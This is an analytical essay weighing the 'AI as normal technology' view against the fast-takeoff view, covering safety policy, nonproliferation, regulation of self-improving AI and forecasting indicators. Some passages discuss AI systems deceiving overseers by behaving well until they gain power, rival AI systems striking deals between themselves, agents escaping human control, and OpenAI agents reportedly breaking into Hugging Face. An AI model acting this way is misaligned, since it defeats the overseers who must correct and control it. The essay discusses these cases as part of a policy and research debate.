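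METR's interviews also suggest that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although the staff described some signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own. This is compatible with the shadow evaluations, because an agent with excellent engineering skills and poor research judgment would fail when left alone for six days but could still save a good researcher a great deal of time. The agents in the shadow evaluations also ran on weaker models than those Anthropic had in-house by October.

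None of these figures measures anything outside an AI company. AECI leans towards tasks that are easy to check, so it could rise quickly while models improved slowly at messy work. But METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam repeats his claim that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities and supports it with newer data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's charts would predict.

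Naam had little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his finding doesn't refute METR's. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research therefore comes from one company, while two others provide the best evidence about how well AI handles real work.

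## Where does this view want safety effort to go, and is that wise?

Narayanan and Kapoor want most safety effort to go into helping society withstand harm and recover from it, and into keeping people in control wherever organisations use AI. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan summarised this policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". He wrote that the world has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track. But resilience takes years to build, so the signs that Anthropic's research has sped up make this approach harder to defend than it was in April 2025.

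### The programme

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment (AI acting against the intentions of its developer or user), and slower, systemic harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They think that if AI is normal technology, the systemic harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones. Systemic harms need no technical breakthrough, because they can arise when people and companies simply use AI to their own advantage, as factory owners used machines in the industrial revolution.

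They borrow their idea of resilience from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They sort the measures they want into four groups:

- **Protecting institutions** that AI may weaken, such as the press and fair labour markets.
- **Building capacity**, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government.
- **Preparing defences**, including early warning systems and incentives for software makers to look for their own flaws with AI.
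- **Spreading AI and its oversight**, through competition, open models that anyone can download, and several regulators instead of one.

The first three groups should help no matter what AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing that group cautiously and being ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat better evidence as a goal in its own right. They find it striking how little anyone knows about how attackers use AI. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, so they miss whatever journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor AI use and failures, and to consider how each policy affects what people can learn. For example, open models let outsiders study the risks, while closed ones make it easier to watch what users do.

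Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects questions such as how fraudsters use chatbots. The AI Futures Project calls this false, estimating that papers on concerns like bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. But the gap could exist even if that estimate is right, because a paper about a biased hiring tool doesn't explain how fraudsters use chatbots.

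### Accidents and rivalry

Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies that build and use AI should be responsible for preventing accidents, with regulators filling the gaps. They point out that races to cut corners are an old problem. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators neglected safety as long as other people bore the cost, and the race ended when regulation made the companies pay.

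"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries are unlikely to race in the same way, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. The superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, and fear of accidents held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. The comparison is only roughly right, because fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and an AI agent that escapes human control can cross them much more easily.

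This argument has two more serious gaps. The first is social media, where companies have competed hard for attention with little regard for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular feed. The second is military AI, which they leave out. The AI Futures Project objects that armed forces depend on models from civilian companies, so military rivalry can stop a government from regulating those companies. That objection is right, and it applies to the part of the industry where self-improvement would happen.

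### Cyber defence and DNA orders

The programme is most concrete about misuse. If a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no way to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal a password, because only the fraudster knows the email's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence, and that email filters, browsers and operating systems must provide most of the protection.

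In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the internet survived earlier security threats. When worms began spreading through networks, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded with safer browsers, faster fixes and bounties for anyone who reported a flaw, and nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers, which came later, find flaws by feeding software odd inputs on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

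Kapoor and Narayanan expect the change to language models to cause some difficulty. They want public investment in using AI to test the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, all of which have weak defences.

But the slow diffusion that *AI as Normal Technology* describes is a problem for defence. A hospital adopts new security tools slowly for the same reasons it adopts anything slowly, while an attacker can use a new model at once. Repairs can also do damage. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), describes a week in November in which cyber incidents rose again. The explanations mostly ruled out an attack and included rushed repairs that had crashed systems. He is plainly sceptical of these explanations, but if they are true, defending quickly carries its own risks.

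Restricting a dangerous model for a while can therefore help, if defenders use the time. Let *d* be the length of the delay and *h* the time defenders need to fix half of the remaining flaws. The share they fix before attackers get the model is

1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*).

To use invented figures, defenders who need six months to halve the number of flaws would fix 37% of them during a four-month delay, while those who need two months would fix 75%. Defenders who do nothing would gain nothing from the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that a delay is worth little without investment in defence, but better defence also makes a short delay more valuable. They partly accept this, since they say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

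Their other case is biological attacks, where some of the materials an attacker would need come from companies that sell made-to-order DNA. These companies can check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps. Such checks work equally well whether the attacker learned from a textbook or a chatbot.

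Even critics of the normal-technology view have reason to support this. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay on LessWrong, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), the United States had a national policy on screening by late November 2026. The comparison with cyber defence has limits, though. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that for people's immune systems, so the balance between attack and defence may be much worse in biology.

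### Why they think nonproliferation is brittle

Nonproliferation means preventing harm by restricting who can build or obtain capable AI, for example through licences for developers or a ban on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their methods, and any large state can afford to train a leading model. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to tighten the restrictions continually to keep them working.

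Inspectors trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can at least look for enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Even so, the effort has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. They don't expect the controls to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, because they think open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones.

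"AI as Normal Technology" calls it brittle to rely on keeping advanced AI in a few hands, because a society without other defenses would be exposed if somebody leaked a model or discovered a much cheaper way to train one. Concentration brings risks too. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a single dominant AI model could likewise expose every product that depends on it.

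The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI more widely would help a government respond to an emergency. It asks whether officials could tighten sanctions on a terrorist group more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. But it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, because it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

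The bank example gives governments good reason to think that concentration makes it easier to stop something quickly, but they also have to worry about it making failures worse, as it did with the Windows worms. Nonproliferation also does nothing about the companies that are licensed to have the models, which would surely have included OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

In *Locked Down* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks governments will take control of frontier AI regardless, because it threatens their monopoly on violence. By August 2026, American officials were already considering restrictions on open models. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, but wants measures that spread some of the power instead of only concentrating it.

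### Thompson and "extraordinary" intervention

Thompson calls the original essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI, but asks, "But what if it's wrong?" He worries that the first country to achieve self-improving AI could gain a lasting lead in global power. He also thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because some of its abilities surprise even its developers. He concludes that the government may need extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

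Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he hasn't said what those rules would be, so they offer their own definition of an extraordinary intervention. It has three features:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
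- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention can be extraordinary without all three, but the more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan cite past overreactions. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

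A month after their reply, the White House provided a test of the definition. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that shut down Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for at least a week. The administration said someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173* (2026), the trick was to ask Fable to fix a piece of code. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, and an attacker can then exploit that flaw. Older models that stayed on sale found the same flaws easily.

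This intervention had all three features, and it achieved little relative to its downsides. The episode also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that people can't easily separate a model's ability to attack from its ability to defend. It is weaker evidence against restrictions in general, because a legislature could write a more careful rule, such as one that gives defenders access to a model before everyone else.

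Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who writes about AI policy, argued in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with rare catastrophes, so some regulation is necessary. He feared that policymakers who had ignored the danger would eventually panic and demand much stricter rules than he thinks are needed.

Thompson's point about surprising abilities deserves a better answer than it got. Screening DNA orders protects against one danger people already understand, while holding back a model protects against all its dangers, including those nobody has thought of. Some resilience measures, such as backups and spare hospital capacity, are general too, but they limit damage after something has gone wrong.

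Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that American governments are bad at building resilience. Building it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while one executive order can stop a company. Their case is therefore strongest as a warning that if governments neglect resilience, they will eventually have to take drastic action, which will work less well. Someone who shares Thompson's fears should find that persuasive, but might still want restrictions until the defences are ready.

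### Can people control AI without aligning it?

Narayanan and Kapoor see a very limited role for alignment (giving AI the right goals) and for its opposite, having a person approve everything an AI system does. Either the person will start approving everything without checking, or their company will lose business to a rival that skips the approvals. Between these extremes, they would use ordinary engineering methods, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and ways to stop it or undo its actions.

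Narayanan and Kapoor think these methods can be enough because organisations extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI system that behaved well only until it gained power could pass such early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an important engineering problem, but they think people have advantages in dealing with it, such as being able to examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception.

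The AI Futures Project accepts most of this for AI close to human ability. In its own scenario, a mediocre system of control helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. For far more capable AI, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, which nothing will stop. Intelligence agencies therefore combine computer security with efforts to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, which is the equivalent of alignment.

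The comparison helps but doesn't settle the matter for either side. Intelligence agencies check their employees' loyalty and also limit what each of them can see, because the checks sometimes fail. Mossad is dangerous partly because it has money, agents and a state behind it, which are the kinds of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep from AI. The critics answer that a sufficiently capable system would find ways to get that power. So the claim that control is enough depends on the earlier claim that better AI would not bring overwhelming power.

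Control has problems even when AI is near human level. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the two main ways of checking whether a model is safe have started to break down, which weakens the audits and monitoring that control depends on. Using AI to monitor AI also requires some AI that people can trust. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, America and China each rely on AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal between themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones, which reduces the need for alignment but doesn't eliminate it.

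### Is catastrophic misalignment too speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero and research could tell us whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because an analyst who gives it a 10% chance in the next decade is uncertain about events that haven't been decided yet, and further observation won't help much.

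Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of weighing such risks, multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability. Insurers can base probabilities on past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the deck. Experts have no comparable basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they offer personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The harm from acting is just as uncertain. If AI proves normal, drastic restrictions would concentrate it in a few companies, keep it from people who need it for defence, and limit everyone's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, whichever side is right.

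The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Research could reduce uncertainty about nuclear war, for example by revealing whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI might erode trust in society, even though nobody has a precise model of how that might happen.

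The last point is the most damaging, because it suggests a double standard. One possible defense is that restricting people's freedom requires grounded probabilities but supporting the press does not. That rule would be reasonable, but it is about policies, not about which risks to take seriously.

The asteroid is also an odd example to use when arguing for less attention to speculative risks, since that 2% is why astronomers tracked it. If deflecting it had required ten years of preparation and its path had become clear only five years before impact, people would have had to start work before they knew whether it would hit. AI could be similar if the decisive evidence arrives only once a system is too capable to control.

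Unreliable probabilities can still be good enough for some decisions. A measure is worth taking if the chance that it prevents a disaster is greater than its cost as a fraction of the disaster's cost. Suppose estimates of that chance run from 0.1% to 10%. They don't settle whether to adopt a measure that costs 1% as much as the disaster, because some estimates are below 1% and others are above it. But they all support a measure that costs 0.01% as much. So the objection to subjective probabilities is much weaker against cheap measures than against drastic ones.

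The AI Futures Project's main historical example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a debate between "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who noted that very bad scenarios seldom come true. The project thinks people who dismiss speculative risks make the base-raters' mistake. It acknowledges that other scares, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, and says it asks only that people not treat uncertainty as proof of safety. One pandemic can't show how often such warnings are right, but this one does show that waiting for certainty can do great harm when a danger grows quickly.

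The two sides also disagree about whether to prepare early for distant dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity would have been futile. The AI Futures Project replies that early work could help even if transformative AI is a lifetime away. Doctors could have slowed antibiotic resistance by prescribing more carefully decades ago, and cities could have built more houses before housing became unaffordable.

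AI is closer to the antibiotics example. Researchers can already study how AI systems come to pursue goals their makers didn't intend, whereas nobody in 1780 could experiment on a power station. That justifies alignment research now, even if AI develops slowly, but not restrictions whose drawbacks would begin now and whose benefits might be fifty years away.

### Regulating the closed loop

In September 2026 Narayanan proposed closed-loop self-improvement as a target for regulation, which comes much closer to his opponents' concerns. In the Substack note (posted as aisnakeoil) where he welcomed the human bottleneck in research, he called it arguably "a much more important and tractable target" than computing power, superintelligence or levels of harm.

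A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but the threshold goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power two years after lawmakers set it. A rule about closed loops would address the dangerous activity itself, however much computing power it used.

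*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* had already proposed a moratorium on autonomous systems without a person in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Its author guessed that this might make people 20% safer. The idea matters more coming from Narayanan, because he and Kapoor had argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, whereas this rule would regulate development.

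The rule would be only mildly extraordinary by his and Kapoor's own test. It is precautionary, but it would restrict the companies that create the danger, and a legislature could pass it in the normal way.

Dean Ball similarly distinguishes weak from strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make better versions of it. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development everywhere, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. For weak recursion, he would settle for outside evaluators, disclosure and audits.

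Ball reads METR's study of Anthropic as evidence of weak recursion only. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects people did most of the specifying. Ball now works at OpenAI, which a ban on weak recursion would hurt, although he says he speaks only for himself. His reading still seems right, since METR's interviews suggested that AI was mainly assisting researchers. But he also says weak recursion could make progress over the next year or so faster than ever before and significantly raise the risks in areas such as biology, so it could be dangerous without turning into strong recursion.

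It is also hard to say exactly when a loop closes. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* places AI research systems on a scale from those with a person in the loop to fully closed ones. Between the extremes, a company might have one employee approve each new experiment without understanding it, which would keep the loop formally open. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who approve every decision tend to become rubber stamps, so a good rule would have to test whether people understood the research well enough to stop it. Regulators would need access to a company's internal work to check this.

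Current proposals mostly use simpler tests. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). It would also require companies to report risks from their internal use of AI. A regulator would need this kind of information to notice AI starting to improve itself.

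The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes something closer to Narayanan's idea. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. A company that did such research would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as building new applications and spreading AI's benefits, where Narayanan and Kapoor already want the effort to go. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026), Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the institute recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

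The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested a rule that would also limit concentration. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the next rival could do the same. He says he doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself and only meant to show what a company that claimed to want a slowdown should do.

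The AI companies have accepted the principle in statements that don't bind them. OpenAI wrote of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", a passage that Narayanan welcomed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

These proposals bring the two sides much closer on what to forbid than on what to prioritise. Narayanan can now support a rule against the event his opponents fear most, but for him it is one safeguard in a programme mostly about other things. The AI Futures Project thinks the dangerous period starts earlier. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms are already improving three times as fast as they would without AI while people still direct the research. A rule that applied only once the loop had closed would take effect after much of the acceleration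 had happened, when its enforcers had the least time to act.

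## Where do the two sides agree, and what evidence would change their minds?

In November 2025 the two camps agreed on most of what would happen before 2029. They disagreed about what would follow if AI learned to do everything that people do, and about whether a laboratory could build such AI. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts so much earlier that the two camps may no longer agree on some of these points.

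### The joint statement

Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Carlini published an eleven-point statement in Asterisk. The first five points are forecasts and the rest are about policy.

1. AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another, and when it automates part of AI research, some other part will hold the work back.
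2. Strong AGI built and put to use within the next decade would not be normal.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon. By 2027 or 2028, a single system might outscore the best humans on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks. None of the signatories would be very surprised if it couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and at the start of that year AI won't yet discover new science independently.
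5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment. People should invest in research on it, but they should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other defences.
7. Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
8. Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
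9. Governments need enough technical expertise to follow AI's progress and help evaluate models.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn its weaknesses by using it.
11. Rapid progress made in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The first two points follow largely from the definition of strong AGI. A system that learns, adapts and switches tasks as well as the best humans would not get stuck where today's AI does, so hardly anyone could call it normal. The two sides still disagree about how to build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from the real world, not just in a laboratory. If strong AGI arrived gradually this way, they think their framework could remain useful.

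They also disagree about how long AI's weaknesses will last. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought developers would plausibly fix failures like the botched flight booking within five years, and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these fixes to take much longer and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The main policy disagreement is over how much to rely on controlling AI that hasn't been aligned. *AI 2027* trusts this approach less, but is more open to eventually letting AI make important decisions, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of what people do.

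Point 4 already looks doubtful. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters as giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would nearly meet the definition of strong AGI, so the most confident of them can hardly still expect strong AGI to arrive after 2028.

A reported proof also casts doubt on the forecast about science. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds up, AI helped make a major discovery more than two years before 2029. But a person took part, so it wasn't clearly the independent discovery the signatories had in mind.

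### Two different cruxes

The AI Futures Project's main crux, the claim on which its conclusion most depends, is self-improvement. If automated research stalled, superintelligence would come much later and there would be far less reason to hurry, which would badly weaken the fast-takeoff view. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improvement isn't a crux for them, because of the barriers outside the AI. By their account, the normal-technology view would hold even if self-improvement succeeded.

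Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* complicates this. If they are more likely to be wrong once anyone achieves self-improvement, achieving it would be evidence against them, even if it didn't settle the matter. Suppose a reader gives their view an 80% chance of being right. She thinks self-improvement has a 30% chance of arriving if they are right and an 80% chance if they are wrong (all three figures are invented). If it arrives, the chance that they are right falls to

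(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 60%.

If she becomes sure it won't arrive, the chance rises to 93%. Self-improvement should change Narayanan and Kapoor's view somewhat, but nobody can say by how much because they give no probabilities.

The two sides also want different things from a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor tell the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 will look much like 2025, but they decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They think human choices could lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so they see little point in detailing one. Their position is consistent, but it gives readers little to check against events.

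Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against looking for a middle position. Each worldview is internally consistent, so they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. People who rely on their advice therefore have a strong reason to want early signs that it is failing.

### One prediction and one choice

In *Lab vs. Life*, an essay for Second Thoughts, Steve Newman reduces the normal-technology view to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it no longer follows the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and won't neglect other safety measures.

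Tests of AI systems provide evidence about the prediction, but only the behaviour of organisations can show what people choose. The prediction and the choice are connected, because the better AI gets, the more tempting it is to stop supervising it.

Newman points out that AI might not follow the pattern of a normal technology even if it isn't brilliant. Large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could watch every training experiment and stop the bad ones early, which would free chips for better ones. AI could have this advantage in speed and numbers even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, skilled people are already near the limit in fields such as forecasting.

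### Does skill transfer from the laboratory?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate Asterisk published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would count as evidence for or against the prediction. Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspected that AI companies could train a very flexible system almost entirely on games, code, simulations and their own internal work. In her example, ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000.

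Narayanan agreed that transfer on that scale would count heavily against his view. He accepted or proposed several tests of it:

- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- Developers create some real-world ability purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, or interviewing a client and drafting an effective legal complaint.
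- A fairly general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights works out of the box in 2025 or 2026.
- A model becomes as fluent as a person in a language it has never seen, using only a phrasebook.

Nobody seems to have met the personal assistant test yet, and its deadline is weeks away. OpenAI released an agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges that such agents struggled to get widespread use. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz described commerce through AI agents as "rising rapidly", but that doesn't show how often the agents get a purchase wrong.

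The data Naam collected from inside OpenAI and Google also support Narayanan's view. Naam suspects that benchmarks leave out the messier parts of a job because a computer can't score them.

Cotra and Narayanan explain such failures differently. Narayanan stresses the consequences of mistakes. A tool that writes research reports can be useful despite its errors, while a shopping agent's errors waste its user's money. Cotra thinks AI lacks a couple of specific abilities, mainly noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples. If she is right, a model that gained these abilities should become reliable at many unrelated jobs at about the same time. If each job instead needs its own long period of practice, reliability should arrive one job at a time. Testing new models on a varied set of real jobs could show which is happening.

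### How much warning would there be?

Cotra mainly fears that companies will use AI almost entirely to speed up research, so that its effects on everyone else arrive late and close together. Narayanan expects the effects to be gradual. He thinks technology normally develops this way, and that people can also help make the effects gradual by measuring the right things. He said that taking costly precautions against a danger that gives no measurable sign beforehand is like preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow.

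Cotra then asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see inside the AI companies and found AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving significant amounts of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to such a view inside a company. METR's findings fell short of Cotra's scenario because people at Anthropic still directed most of the work.

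But the assessment supports her point about warning. METR published its estimate about a year after the faster pace began, and only because Anthropic had invited it in. If the pace had kept doubling every few months, a year's delay would have been far too long.

Narayanan also said he could be persuaded to slow AI down, for example if attackers were gaining an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity as models improved. To measure this, he wanted regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016 and had automated systems attack and defend computers without human help. Cotra asked about a hypothetical trial in which AI talked random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred to secure the supply of materials, but he could imagine supporting some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and open models were not competitive with the best closed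 ones.

### Could either side turn out to be wrong?

Critics can fairly complain that the normal-technology view is hard to falsify. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat new models as evidence against it. The view is also partly advice, so if companies stopped supervising AI and disaster followed, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people should have followed it.

Narayanan argues that people should test worldviews with a collection of indicators and some judgment, because a single yes-or-no question is too narrow. He and Kapoor are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They say that if AI gains those capabilities, their claims about outside barriers will face a much harder test.

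They have also made some claims that could prove false. In the joint statement, they accept that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. But this test would come too late to help anyone plan, because they define strong AGI partly by its surroundings and might not recognise it until it was already changing the world. The tests Narayanan accepted in the debate are more useful because people could run them while there was still time to respond.

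The fast-takeoff view is also hard to disprove. If 2027 passes without a takeoff, its supporters can point to their later median forecasts, and if AI speeds up research without causing an intelligence explosion, they can say that people were still the bottleneck. The clearest evidence against the view would be a company whose AI did all the research, including choosing the experiments, while progress stayed near its old pace or quickly slowed. That evidence would also come late. An earlier test is whether AI speeds up research by larger and larger amounts as models improve.

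The forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds. But Lifland moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 mainly because of METR's report, so he could easily move it back.

### How *AI 2027* has done

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace and that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. The project averaged across categories to get that figure, so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate. A simple average of all 15 numerical predictions gives a higher figure, 75%.

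The benchmark results were mixed. The project predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of coding task that AI completes four times out of five, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the project's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

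OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. For 2026, the scenario predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue. In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was close to $70 billion.

Research uplift was well behind the forecast, which matters more because the takeoff depends on it. The AI Futures Project attributes the gap to its starting estimate. It made that estimate, for early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower, and it now thinks uplift in late 2025 was only about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The error could therefore be mostly in the starting estimate, with uplift growing at about the expected rate. But nobody observes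 uplift directly, so the project was comparing one of its own estimates with another.

Later updates were more favourable to the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected, and that Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in 2028. In its August update, the AI Futures Project added estimates of uplift and revenue to its forecasting model. That is sensible, but only figures later than those used to set the model can confirm it.

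METR's November estimate then turned uplift from the scenario's worst result into one of its best. In the scenario, AI makes progress in algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while METR's central estimates imply about 2.4. But METR's range for the overall speed-up runs from about 1.4 to 3.2, so reality may not be ahead of the scenario.

### What to watch

| Indicator | Normal-technology view expects | Fast-takeoff view expects | Latest reading | What would count against each |
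|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research uplift | Gains run into a shortage of real-world data | It keeps rising until AI replaces human researchers, probably in 2027 | About 1.7 at Anthropic, very uncertain | **Normal:** it keeps climbing after people stop directing the research. **Fast:** it stays flat through 2028 despite much better models. |
| Skill at messy work | It lags far behind benchmarks for a long time | The gap closes, probably by 2035 | Well below forecasts at OpenAI and Google, according to Naam | **Normal:** AI trained mostly in a laboratory does a real job reliably. **Fast:** the gap keeps widening. |
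| General personal assistant | It needs long practice in real use | Reliable plausibly by 2030, probably by 2035 | Sales through agents are rising, reliability unclear | **Normal:** one soon works out of the box. **Fast:** assistants still make absurd mistakes in 2035. |
| Authority inside AI companies | People stay in charge | AI takes over the research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, under supervision | **Normal:** AI runs teams and spends large sums unsupervised. **Fast:** AI does all the research and progress barely speeds up. |
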